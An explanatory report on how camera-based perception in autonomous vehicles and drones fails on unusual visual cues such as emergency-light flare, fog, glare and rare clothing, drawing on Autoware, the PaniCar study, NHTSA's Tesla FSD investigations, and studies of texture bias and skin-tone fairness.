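# Robustness of Perception in Autonomous Vehicles and Drones to Unusual Visual Cues

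## How a camera image becomes a vehicle's action

Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems and many drones use cameras to find what is around them. A neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules, turns each image into a list of objects and their locations, which the vehicle uses to steer and brake. These networks work well on scenes that resemble their training data but are less reliable when a scene contains an unusual visual cue. An unusual cue is an appearance, movement or conspicuous feature that is rare in the training data, whether it occurs naturally or someone places it on purpose. A robust system still works correctly when such a cue appears.

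### From the camera to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how engineers built driving software as a chain of separate parts for more than two decades. Autoware, an open-source system of this kind, is a convenient example because its developers publish its settings. By default it finds objects with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, but it also has a setup with six cameras and no lidar.

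Suppose a car with the six cameras is driving at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h, or 13.4 metres per second) and is 35 metres from a crosswalk. A woman steps off the kerb, 3.5 metres from the line the car will take, and walks at 1.4 metres per second.

The cameras produce grids of coloured pixels many times a second, with no labels showing which pixels belong to a person. The detector, a learned model that draws boxes around objects and names them, turns these images into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Autoware's *Perception component design* allows twelve classes, including pedestrian, car, animal and "unknown". A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that a detection has a 90% chance of being correct. Of a hundred detections with that score, only sixty might be correct.

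Each list describes one moment. The tracker receives the lists in sequence, links the detections that belong to the same object, gives that object an identity number and estimates its velocity. In Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the tracker publishes its results ten times a second and can keep tracking an object for a short time after the detector loses it. The tracker now lists the woman as a numbered pedestrian moving towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction stage uses the tracked objects and a map of the lanes to estimate the paths the objects are likely to follow over the next several seconds, and the woman's predicted path crosses the road.

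The planner receives these predicted paths, together with the route, the traffic lights and the car's own motion. It returns a trajectory, usually ten seconds long with a point every tenth of a second, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*. For pedestrians, Autoware's *Crosswalk* says that the planner compares the time the car needs to reach the point where their paths meet (here 35 / 13.4, or 2.6 seconds) with the time the pedestrian needs (3.5 / 1.4, or 2.5 seconds). With the documentation's example settings, the car may drive on if it would arrive more than 4 seconds before her or more than 13 seconds after her. Neither condition is met here, so the planner adds a stop to the trajectory.

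The control stage turns the trajectory into commands. In Autoware, these are a target steering angle and its rate of change, and a target speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The vehicle's electronics convert them into brake pressure.

### The detection threshold and four kinds of error

A detector proposes many more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores. The software discards any box that scores below the detection threshold. This threshold is 0.2 for Autoware's camera detector and 0.35 for its main lidar detector. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also uses 0.20, for stop signs. It presents this threshold as a choice for its own scenario, not as a general safety standard.

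A higher confidence threshold removes more boxes around things that are not there, but it also removes more boxes around real people to whom the detector gave low scores. Autoware's developers plan to add a high-confidence threshold for camera-only detection to reduce false detections, but version 2.0.0 does not have one.

Four different things can go wrong with the list:

- A **miss** is a real object with no box above the threshold. Unless the map or a blocked view gives it another reason, Autoware's planner does not slow down for a crosswalk where the detector has found nobody.
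- A **false alarm** is a box where there is no such object. The crosswalk documentation mentions trees and poles that the software takes for pedestrians, with a sudden stop as the result.
- A **wrong label** is a box in the right place with the wrong class. The crosswalk rule can apply to pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects. A person whom the detector labels "animal" falls outside it, although another module, which stops for obstacles on the path, may still halt the car.
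- A **wrong position** is the right class in the wrong place. Vassilev and colleagues point to collisions that follow from misjudged distances.

Errors in position can also cause errors in estimated speed. If the box around a person standing still drifts 15 centimetres towards the road every tenth of a second, the tracker computes a velocity of 1.5 metres per second, which is walking pace. Trackers combine measurements from several frames, so a single jump has little effect, but a drift that lasts half a second is harder to filter out.

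Fixes for one kind of error tend to cause another. To prevent the sudden stops, Autoware has an option that lets the planner ignore a pedestrian who newly appears in the list and is not moving, at crosswalks with traffic lights. This keeps the vehicle from stopping for the pole, but the planner would also ignore a real person if the detector found that person late and standing still.

### What one lost second costs

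Vassilev and colleagues compute a car's stopping distance from its speed *s* in km/h, the reaction time *r* in seconds and the friction *f* between tyre and road.

stopping distance = (*s* × *r*) / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

The left-hand term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the right-hand term is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75), the sum is 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. One second is slightly slow for an automated vehicle; the paper cites averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds.

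The woman is 35 metres away. If the detector finds her at once, the car stops about 9 metres short of her path.

Now suppose she is wearing something rare in the training data, and for one second the detector gives her a score of 0.15. The threshold is 0.20, so the software discards her box. The tracker has no detection to link, prediction has no path to extend, and the planner works correctly on a list of objects that omits her. The car travels 13.4 metres in that second. Her score then rises to 0.6 and every stage works, but only 21.6 metres remain and the car needs 25.8 to stop. It reaches her path at about 28 km/h while she is still in front of it.

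The planner's rules can worsen the effect of a late detection. To stop in the 8 metres left after the reaction time, the car would have to brake at 11 metres per second squared, but the formula gives a maximum of about 7 on dry asphalt. Autoware's crosswalk module has an option to cancel any stop that requires more than a set deceleration. With that option on, the module may not command a stop after a late detection.

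The same steps can cause needless braking when a harmless object scores above the threshold. A pole beside the crosswalk gets a score of 0.25 as a pedestrian, its bounding box drifts towards the road, the prediction stage extends that drift into a crossing, and the planner stops the car. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would have avoided the one-second delay in responding to the woman, but the system would also have mistaken more poles for pedestrians.

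On wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25), the stopping distance at the same speed is 50.7 metres. Even prompt detection at 35 metres would be too late, so the detector has to find her when she is further away and covers fewer pixels.

### Three kinds of unusual cue, natural and deliberate

Colour and appearance cues concern how something looks in a single frame, such as a costume, an unusual paint finish, or a load that hides the outline of the person carrying it. They mainly affect the detector, as in the example above where a second was lost.

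Movement is what an object does from frame to frame. A detector may correctly box a person crawling or rolling across the road in every frame, but the tracker and the prediction step may still make errors because they rely on assumptions about how people normally move.

Salience is how strongly a feature of the scene draws a viewer's attention or drives a model's output. A bright flashing lamp or a life-sized photograph of a person can dominate the output even when the things that matter for driving are elsewhere in the image. A feature that is salient to a human driver may not be salient to the model, and vice versa. Real objects often combine colour change, motion and salience, as a flashing lamp on a swinging arm does.

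The same cue can be natural or deliberate. People wear carnival costumes without meaning to defeat a pedestrian detector, but someone may put a sticker on a stop sign to make a detector fail. The most elaborate deliberate cue is the adversarial pattern, which an attacker computes to make a model err and can then print on paper or cloth or project onto a surface. Authors differ on which cues count as adversarial. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can amplify or mask an attack, never as attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "adversarial" more broadly and include objects that block the view by accident.

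A detector processes an unusual visual cue the same way whether it occurs naturally or an attacker creates it, because the pixels are the same, but the distinction matters for estimating risk. A fleet can in principle measure how often a natural cue appears. An attacker chooses the time and place, so past driving records are of very little use for predicting how often a deliberate cue will appear.

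### Why training data holds so few rare cases

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift can be broad, as when a model trained on data from a dry city is first used in winter, or it can be limited to one object. Unusual cues mostly involve the narrow kind, where one unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar street.

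More data helps with rare cases, but slowly. If a fleet meets a certain kind of costume once in a million kilometres, ten million kilometres of driving yield ten encounters, and someone has to find them among the ordinary ones and label them. Training also reduces the average error over all examples, so ten encounters hardly affect the result unless engineers give them extra weight. Vassilev and colleagues name the cost of collecting and labelling data and the difficulty of covering every possible situation as obstacles.

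A model that learns by copying human drivers has few or no examples of rare situations to learn from; Nebot and Berrio Perez call them "sparse or absent". They also note that people's reactions to these situations may be inconsistent, so the model may not learn a clear response even from the examples that exist. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which the model practises on rare cases from the fleet and from simulation. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, generates scenes with a tornado or an elephant because such events are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". But simulated data differs from real data, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that training on it can worsen performance on the road.

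### Who has to catch the error

The consequences of a missed detection depend on whether a person is watching. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 on the next street. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only briefly and does not drive the car.

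The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts the number of vehicles with such systems in the millions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An automated driving system, Levels 3 to 5, is meant to do all the driving within set limits, as in a robotaxi. In the example of the lost second, an attentive driver at Level 2 could have braked for the woman while the software had no box for her. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can rely only on its other sensors and software. However, the SAE levels describe the driver's intended role, so the system is still Level 2 when the driver looks away.

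These levels apply only to road vehicles, not to drones. A camera drone that follows a person turns images into movement in fewer steps. It tracks one chosen target, and its flight controller keeps the drone a set distance from that target. A tracking error therefore affects the drone's movement almost directly.

### Separate steps or one model

Many newer driving systems use an end-to-end design, in which engineers train all the stages from sensor data to driving action together, using errors in the final action to correct every earlier stage. The term covers a wide range of designs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes models that map an image and a command directly to an action, and others that learn object detection as a side task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "overloaded" and notes that such systems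 can still have plenty of internal structure.

This structure makes failures easier to investigate. In the modular chain, an engineer can open the list of objects and see that the woman was missing from it. A model that goes straight from pixels to steering has no such list and no detection threshold, so the same weakness appears only as a car that brakes late, and the cause is harder to find.

Both families are on the road or in development in 2026, often in combination. Autoware 2.0 plans with hand-written rules unless the user selects its learned planner. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single network in 2024. It sells the result as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which a human driver must monitor. Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin in June 2025, uses the same approach and relies on cameras alone. Nebot and Berrio Perez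 also list partnerships that plan supervised systems of this type from 2026, including Rivian with Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz with Nvidia.

Waymo had roughly 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which cites a Semafor article. Gupta and Passerone count 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars on its current generation. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* stresses that these cars, too, run a model trained end to end. However, Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the model still produces objects as an intermediate result. It also includes a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A separate layer of onboard software then checks each trajectory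 before the car follows it.

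## Glare, fog and flashing lights

Strong or scattered light can degrade an image before the detector processes it. Even an ordinary object, such as a parked car, can then look unlike the pictures in the training data.

### How light damages an image

A camera sensor collects light during the exposure, the time the shutter is open. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, extra light doesn't change the recorded value, so any detail in that part of the scene is lost.

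A simple camera might record brightness from 0 to 255, with its exposure set so that the side of a parked car reads 100. A lamp on the car's roof 50 times as bright would need a value of 5,000, but the camera records 255. If the camera shortens the exposure until the lamp reads 250, the side of the car drops to 5, which is almost black. Cameras built for cars reduce this problem by combining long and short exposures, but a low sun can still exceed their range. Reflective clothing in headlights can also saturate part of a night image.

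Bright light also scatters inside the lens and lands on pixels that should be dark. This lens flare can cover both the lamp and objects next to it. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern coatings reduce flare but no lens is entirely immune, and that tiny scratches from everyday use add to the flare.

In fog or dust, the scattering happens between the object and the camera. Droplets and particles deflect some of the light coming from the object and send in stray light from the sun or the car's own headlights. The object's contrast with its background therefore shrinks with distance:

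remaining contrast = 0.05^(*d* / *V*)

Here *d* is the distance to the object and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. Because the loss depends on distance, brightening the whole image uniformly cannot reverse it.

Many LED lamps flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure may take its picture while the lamp is off. If a lamp pulses 92 times a second and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the lamp completes slightly more than three pulses between frames. Each frame therefore shows the lamp slightly later in its cycle, and in the video it appears to blink twice a second.

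A police car's visible flashing is much slower. Feldman and colleagues measured one set of lamps at about 1.3 cycles a second, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 23 frames per cycle. They filmed at 24, 30, 60 and 120 frames a second and found that the frame rate made no difference to the detector's scores. This is expected, because even at 24 frames a second the camera records each cycle many times.

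The detector's scores became less stable as Feldman and colleagues slowed the shutter from 1/500 to 1/30 of a second, which lets in about 17 times as much light. Raising the sensor's sensitivity (its ISO setting) made the scores more stable, even though higher sensitivity also brightens the picture. The paper does not give the shutter speed for that test. It would explain the result if the phone used for filming automatically shortened its exposure as the sensitivity rose.

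### What emergency lights do to a detector

Between 2018 and 2021, Teslas running the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a repost of a WIRED article, reports that NHTSA investigated these crashes for three years, which led to a large recall of the Autopilot software. The agency concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to make sure drivers paid attention, but this did not explain why the cars themselves had not reacted.

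Ben Nassi, a security researcher at the university, suspected the flashing lights, because ambulances, police cars and fire engines differ in shape and size. An early version of the team's study named the effect EpileptiCar and used only five dashcams, from HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The 2025 version, PaniCar, adds the front cameras of a Tesla Model 3 and of a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The paper classes the dashcams as Level 1 products, although they only warn the driver, and the study used them only as cameras.

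The team ran the footage through four public detectors: YOLO (mostly version 9), Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. All four were trained on COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

In the first test, the Tesla's camera filmed a white Honda Civic carrying a red and blue light bar, with the lights off and then on for 15 seconds each. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with stable scores above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In one frame SSD gave the car 0.03, compared with 0.98 in a frame with the lights off. The team then filmed a car with blue lights using all seven products and a Samsung phone, and SSD's scores again dropped below 0.4.

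With Autoware's camera threshold of 0.2, a car that scores 0.4 would stay on the list, but a car that scores 0.03 would not.

To check that the flashing caused the swings, the researchers measured how often the scores rose and fell. All four detectors showed a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, but only when the lights were on. A light sensor pointed at the same lamps in a laboratory measured the same frequency. This is good evidence that the flashes cause the swings, probably through flare, which changes the recorded colours of the car's body from frame to frame.

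The effect varied a lot between light units. The team mounted two units on a car, each with seven flash patterns, and filmed all 14 patterns with the AZDOME dashcam. With the blue unit, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames, even at a threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue unit, 20% of the detector's scores were below 0.4. Colour alone probably does not explain the difference, because single blue, yellow and red lamps all made the scores less stable in another test. The results may differ with other cameras.

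Darkness made the dips worse. The researchers placed a phone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta with flashing lights and filmed it every 15 minutes as daylight faded. The lowest Faster R-CNN score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, the scores stayed high even in the dark.

Faster R-CNN's average score also varied with distance, peaking at 10 metres. At closer range, the lamps saturated much of the image. Further away, the car was small and the glare could hide it completely. At 30 metres, the car filled only 0.9% of the frame, and the detector missed it in the worst frame.

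### Why tracking did not help, and what lost frames cost

Feldman and colleagues paired Faster R-CNN with three trackers (OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack). None made up for the lost detections, because a tracker has nothing new to link when the detector stops outputting boxes.

A tracker that briefly keeps lost objects on its list, as Autoware's does, could cover a gap of a few frames if it was already tracking the parked car. The published comparison shows scores over time but not how long each tracker kept the car on its list, so it does not show how much this would help.

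On a motorway, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) moves one metre per frame if its camera records 30 frames a second. If the detector's confidence score for a parked police car stays below the threshold for 15 frames, the approaching car travels 15 metres without detecting it.

A car at this speed needs 92 metres to stop on dry asphalt, according to the stopping-distance formula in the previous section with a one-second reaction time. Suppose the detector would normally find the police car at 100 metres. After 15 lost frames, only 85 metres remain, and the car hits the police car at about 37 km/h.

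Fifteen frames is a long gap, about two-thirds of a flash cycle at 1.3 cycles a second. If the red and blue unit's low scores came in a single run each cycle, at the same rate, each gap would last about five frames. The car would then lose 5 metres and stop with 3 metres to spare. These figures also assume that the detector behaves the same at 100 metres as it does close up, but the PaniCar tests went no further than 30 metres.

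### Why PaniCar does not explain the Tesla crashes

The study's main limitation is that Feldman and colleagues ran public detectors on the footage. They had no access to the software that Tesla or the other makers use, which may already cope with flashing lights, and they did not test whether any car failed to brake. The Teslas in the 16 crashes also had radar, and the paper does not explain why it failed to prevent them. Nassi told WIRED, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles."

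NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately when emergency lights were flashing in the driving scene. It did not name the systems or give a cause.

Tesla thanked the team but treated the finding as a security matter, saying that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. However, any ambulance at an accident produces such light without an attacker.

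### Caracetamol, a proposed repair

One possible fix is to remove the flare before the image reaches the detector. PaniCar tested four existing flare-removal methods on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, and none gave a useful improvement. Faster R-CNN averaged 0.63 on the original frames and between 0.44 and 0.59 after flare removal, while YOLOv3 went from 0.50 to between 0.30 and 0.51. Removing flare can make an image look better to a person but harder for a detector to process. Three of the methods also took more than 40 milliseconds per image, too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds.

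The team's fix, Caracetamol, uses a network to remove the flare from each frame, then passes the result to a copy of the detector that has had extra training on emergency lights. The original detector separately processes the untouched frame. A final step merges the two lists of objects, so that Caracetamol cannot lose anything the original detector would have found.

Night images of emergency lights are scarce, so for the extra training the researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night images from a public driving dataset, using either a short script or a second neural network. The script gave better results. With flare removal, YOLOv3 averaged 0.71 after training on the scripted flashes and 0.48 after training on the network's more elaborate ones.

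The table shows the results with the scripted flashes. The times are for an RTX 3090, a graphics card that speeds up neural networks.

| Detector | Average score, original | With extra training only | With extra training and flare removal | Lowest score, original and repaired | Time per frame, without and with flare removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 21 → 26 ms |
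| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 32 → 37 ms |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | not reported |

For Faster R-CNN, nearly all of the gain came from the extra training, which adds no delay. YOLOv3 needed both parts. Its scores became steadier but not uniformly higher. The share above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, while the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. SSD improved only a little.

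The flare removal adds 5 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 15 centimetres. This delay is worth accepting if the flare removal prevents several lost frames. However, the timings cover only the path with flare removal. The full design also runs the original detector on every frame, which needs extra computing power.

Feldman and colleagues measured how confidently the detectors recognised real vehicles, but not how often the detectors raised false alarms by reporting vehicles that were not there. Caracetamol keeps everything the original detector finds and adds the retrained copy's detections, so it could increase false alarms and cause needless braking. A carmaker would have to measure the false alarm rate before using Caracetamol.

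### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

PaniCar describes a failure mechanism but doesn't document a crash caused by it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns real crashes, but the agency has published little about what happened inside the software.

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes, to assess how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility. Cannon reports in *NHTSA investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature following crashes* that the cars crashed after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and that one car killed a pedestrian.

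FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when the camera images become too poor. This check is necessary because a detector returns the same empty list whether the road is clear or glare hides the car ahead.

The agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with late or absent warnings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

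A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 30 metres a second, a driver alerted one second before impact has 30 metres to look up, understand the situation and brake, but braking alone takes about 62 metres on dry asphalt.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The company later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

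The nine crashes are not enough to calculate a crash rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how far cars had driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, though not separately for fog or glare.

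On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said a breakthrough it called "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The term may mean that the network receives the sensor's raw measurements before the camera's software compresses them into an ordinary image. This could preserve differences between very bright areas that normal processing would flatten. It could not restore detail in a saturated pixel, or separate a car's light from light that fog or the lens has scattered onto the same pixel. Tesla has not published test results showing how much it helps.

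The agency closed PE24031 and replaced it the same day with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. In the document opening the analysis, NHTSA extended its concern about the original warning system to the updated one, and listed six more recent incidents that might be related.

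### What the regulator asked Tesla

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 numbered requests. Several concern photon counting: how it works, which cars have it, and whether it would have helped in each crash. Another is for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

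The letter also shows that a warning system can face the same trade-off as a detector. A sensitive setting would detect more fog and glare but would also interrupt drivers when the cameras were working well. The agency asks Tesla for the thresholds used by two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for counts of their correct and incorrect results. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards.

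In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver who is not looking at the screen could easily miss it. NHTSA is asking why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. It is also asking how much time passes between the first appearance of fog or glare, the system's recognition of it, the alert and any handover to the driver. Those figures would show whether most of the delay comes from recognising poor visibility or from alerting the driver.

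The agency also asks whether Tesla's advertising describes FSD accurately to drivers. The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a post that said the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes him has less reason to watch the road closely in fog, where FSD is most likely to require the driver's intervention.

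Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond fully or face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. By early December 2026, no response was public. NHTSA had announced no recall over the visibility problem, and the engineering analysis was still open.

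## Unusual colours, clothing and surfaces

A detector can miss a person or object in a sharp, well-exposed image because the colour, clothing or surface is rare in the training data. Unusual clothing may leave a person's outline unchanged, so its effect depends on which image features the network uses.

### How a network comes to rely on surface features

During training, a network adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on the example images. Any feature that usually appears with a label helps it do this, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the object is.

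If 98 of every 100 fire engines in the training images are red, a network that has learned "large, boxy and red" labels those 98 correctly. The ladder and the outline would work for all 100, but redness is easier to learn because it shows in any small patch of the vehicle. The other two still cause errors during training, but a large network can memorise those images without learning what fire engines have in common. It then does well on new images from the city where the training images were taken, but badly in a town with yellow fire engines.

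Small patches of an image carry a surprising amount of information about what it shows. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that adds up evidence from 9 × 9 pixel patches but cannot learn how they fit together. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, the network's five best guesses included the right label for 70% of images. An ordinary network, which can use the whole picture, reached 93%.

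### The cat with elephant skin

To find out which cue networks follow, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People and four networks sorted the images into 16 categories. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their analysis from small local filters and were the standard design at the time. The researchers then calculated:

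shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 96%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22%, and the other three networks scored between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50's top answer for the cat was "Indian elephant".

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures scored 81%. Training the network on both the repainted and the original pictures, then on the originals alone, raised the accuracy of a detector built on it from 70.7 to 75.1 on a standard detection benchmark. The network's design had stayed the same, so the training images must have caused much of the reliance on texture.

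### What newer tests found

Later researchers found problems with the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that because shape bias is a ratio, a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the mixed images are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

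The score can rise without any change to the network. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. Some of the jump from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect weaker use of texture rather than better use of shape.

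In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than making two cues compete. They turned images grey to remove colour, smoothed them to reduce texture, or cut them into 36 tiles and shuffled these to break up local shape. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same viewer's accuracy on the original images.

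| Viewer | Colour removed | Texture smoothed | Tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.9 | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 85.9 | 76.1 | 21.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 96.9 | 92.5 | 64.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 98.4 | 94.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and parts of an object, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling destroyed more than 80% of the shape information. The older ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when half the texture was removed, which still suggests that it used texture a good deal.

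The newer models in the table are closer to humans on all three tests. MobileNetV3, designed for devices with little computing power, is the furthest from them. A small network in a cheap camera or drone may therefore be more sensitive to surface appearance than results for large models suggest.

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on its training images. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks trained on line drawings before colour photographs classified images by shape more often than networks trained only on photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that removing colour noticeably reduced their accuracy. Those networks classified types of land, such as fields and housing, so the result does not directly apply to drones that detect people or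 cars.

### Separating colour from brightness

Repainting a car usually changes its brightness as well as its colour. A common formula for turning a colour pixel grey is:

grey value = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

A red door with RGB values (200, 0, 0) and a dark green door with (0, 102, 0) both have a grey value of 60, while a white door with (200, 200, 200) has a grey value of 200. Against a road with a grey value of 80, changing the door from red to green changes only its colour, but changing it from red to white also makes it much brighter than the road instead of slightly darker. A fair test of colour therefore has to keep the grey value fixed. Comparisons between black and white cars, or black and white clothes, test brightness.

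The clearest evidence on colour comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who found that people and networks recognised grey pictures of objects, including cars and trucks, about as well as coloured ones. In the table above, the networks lost between 2% and 14% of their accuracy when colour was removed. On average, colour is a weak cue for recognising everyday objects. It matters more where it defines the class, as with a red traffic light.

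However, a grey car differs from a car in a rare colour. Burgert and colleagues also gave objects false colours by swapping the red, green and blue values of each image, and found broadly similar patterns. Both tests used photographs with one main object, whereas a detector on the road must also find small and partly hidden objects.

### Skin tone

Studies disagree about whether skin tone affects pedestrian detection. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted large, clearly visible pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and measured average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. Average precision was 4 to 10% lower for the darker-skinned group, and neither time of day nor blocked views explained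 the gap.

The test set contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 0.17 for the darker-skinned group, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the gap between the groups. Confirming a gap of 0.05 would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The gap persisted across many models and settings and also appeared in the larger training set, which supports a real effect. The training set had 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people, and this imbalance could itself produce such a gap.

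In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight existing detectors and found that, on average, they missed lighter-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians at almost the same rate (30.2% and 29.7%). Three detectors did show a significant gap, missing lighter-skinned pedestrians more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

The two studies probably used largely the same people. Li and colleagues used 3,513 existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K, exactly the number in Wilson's training set. But the studies used different detectors and measures. Li and colleagues counted only misses, while Wilson's measure, average precision, also falls with false alarms and, in its stricter versions, with boxes that fit loosely.

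*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a detector on another image collection, with 1,000 images for each skin tone. The detector found lighter-skinned people somewhat more often, but its confidence did not differ significantly between groups.

Lighting had a much larger effect than skin tone in Li's data. The average miss rate rose from 27% by day to 47% at night for lighter-skinned people, and from 27% to 44% for darker-skinned people. It rose in both groups from about 27% in the images with the most contrast to about 45% in those with the least. The groups differed by less than one percentage point at each of the three contrast levels. Size also mattered, as the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults.

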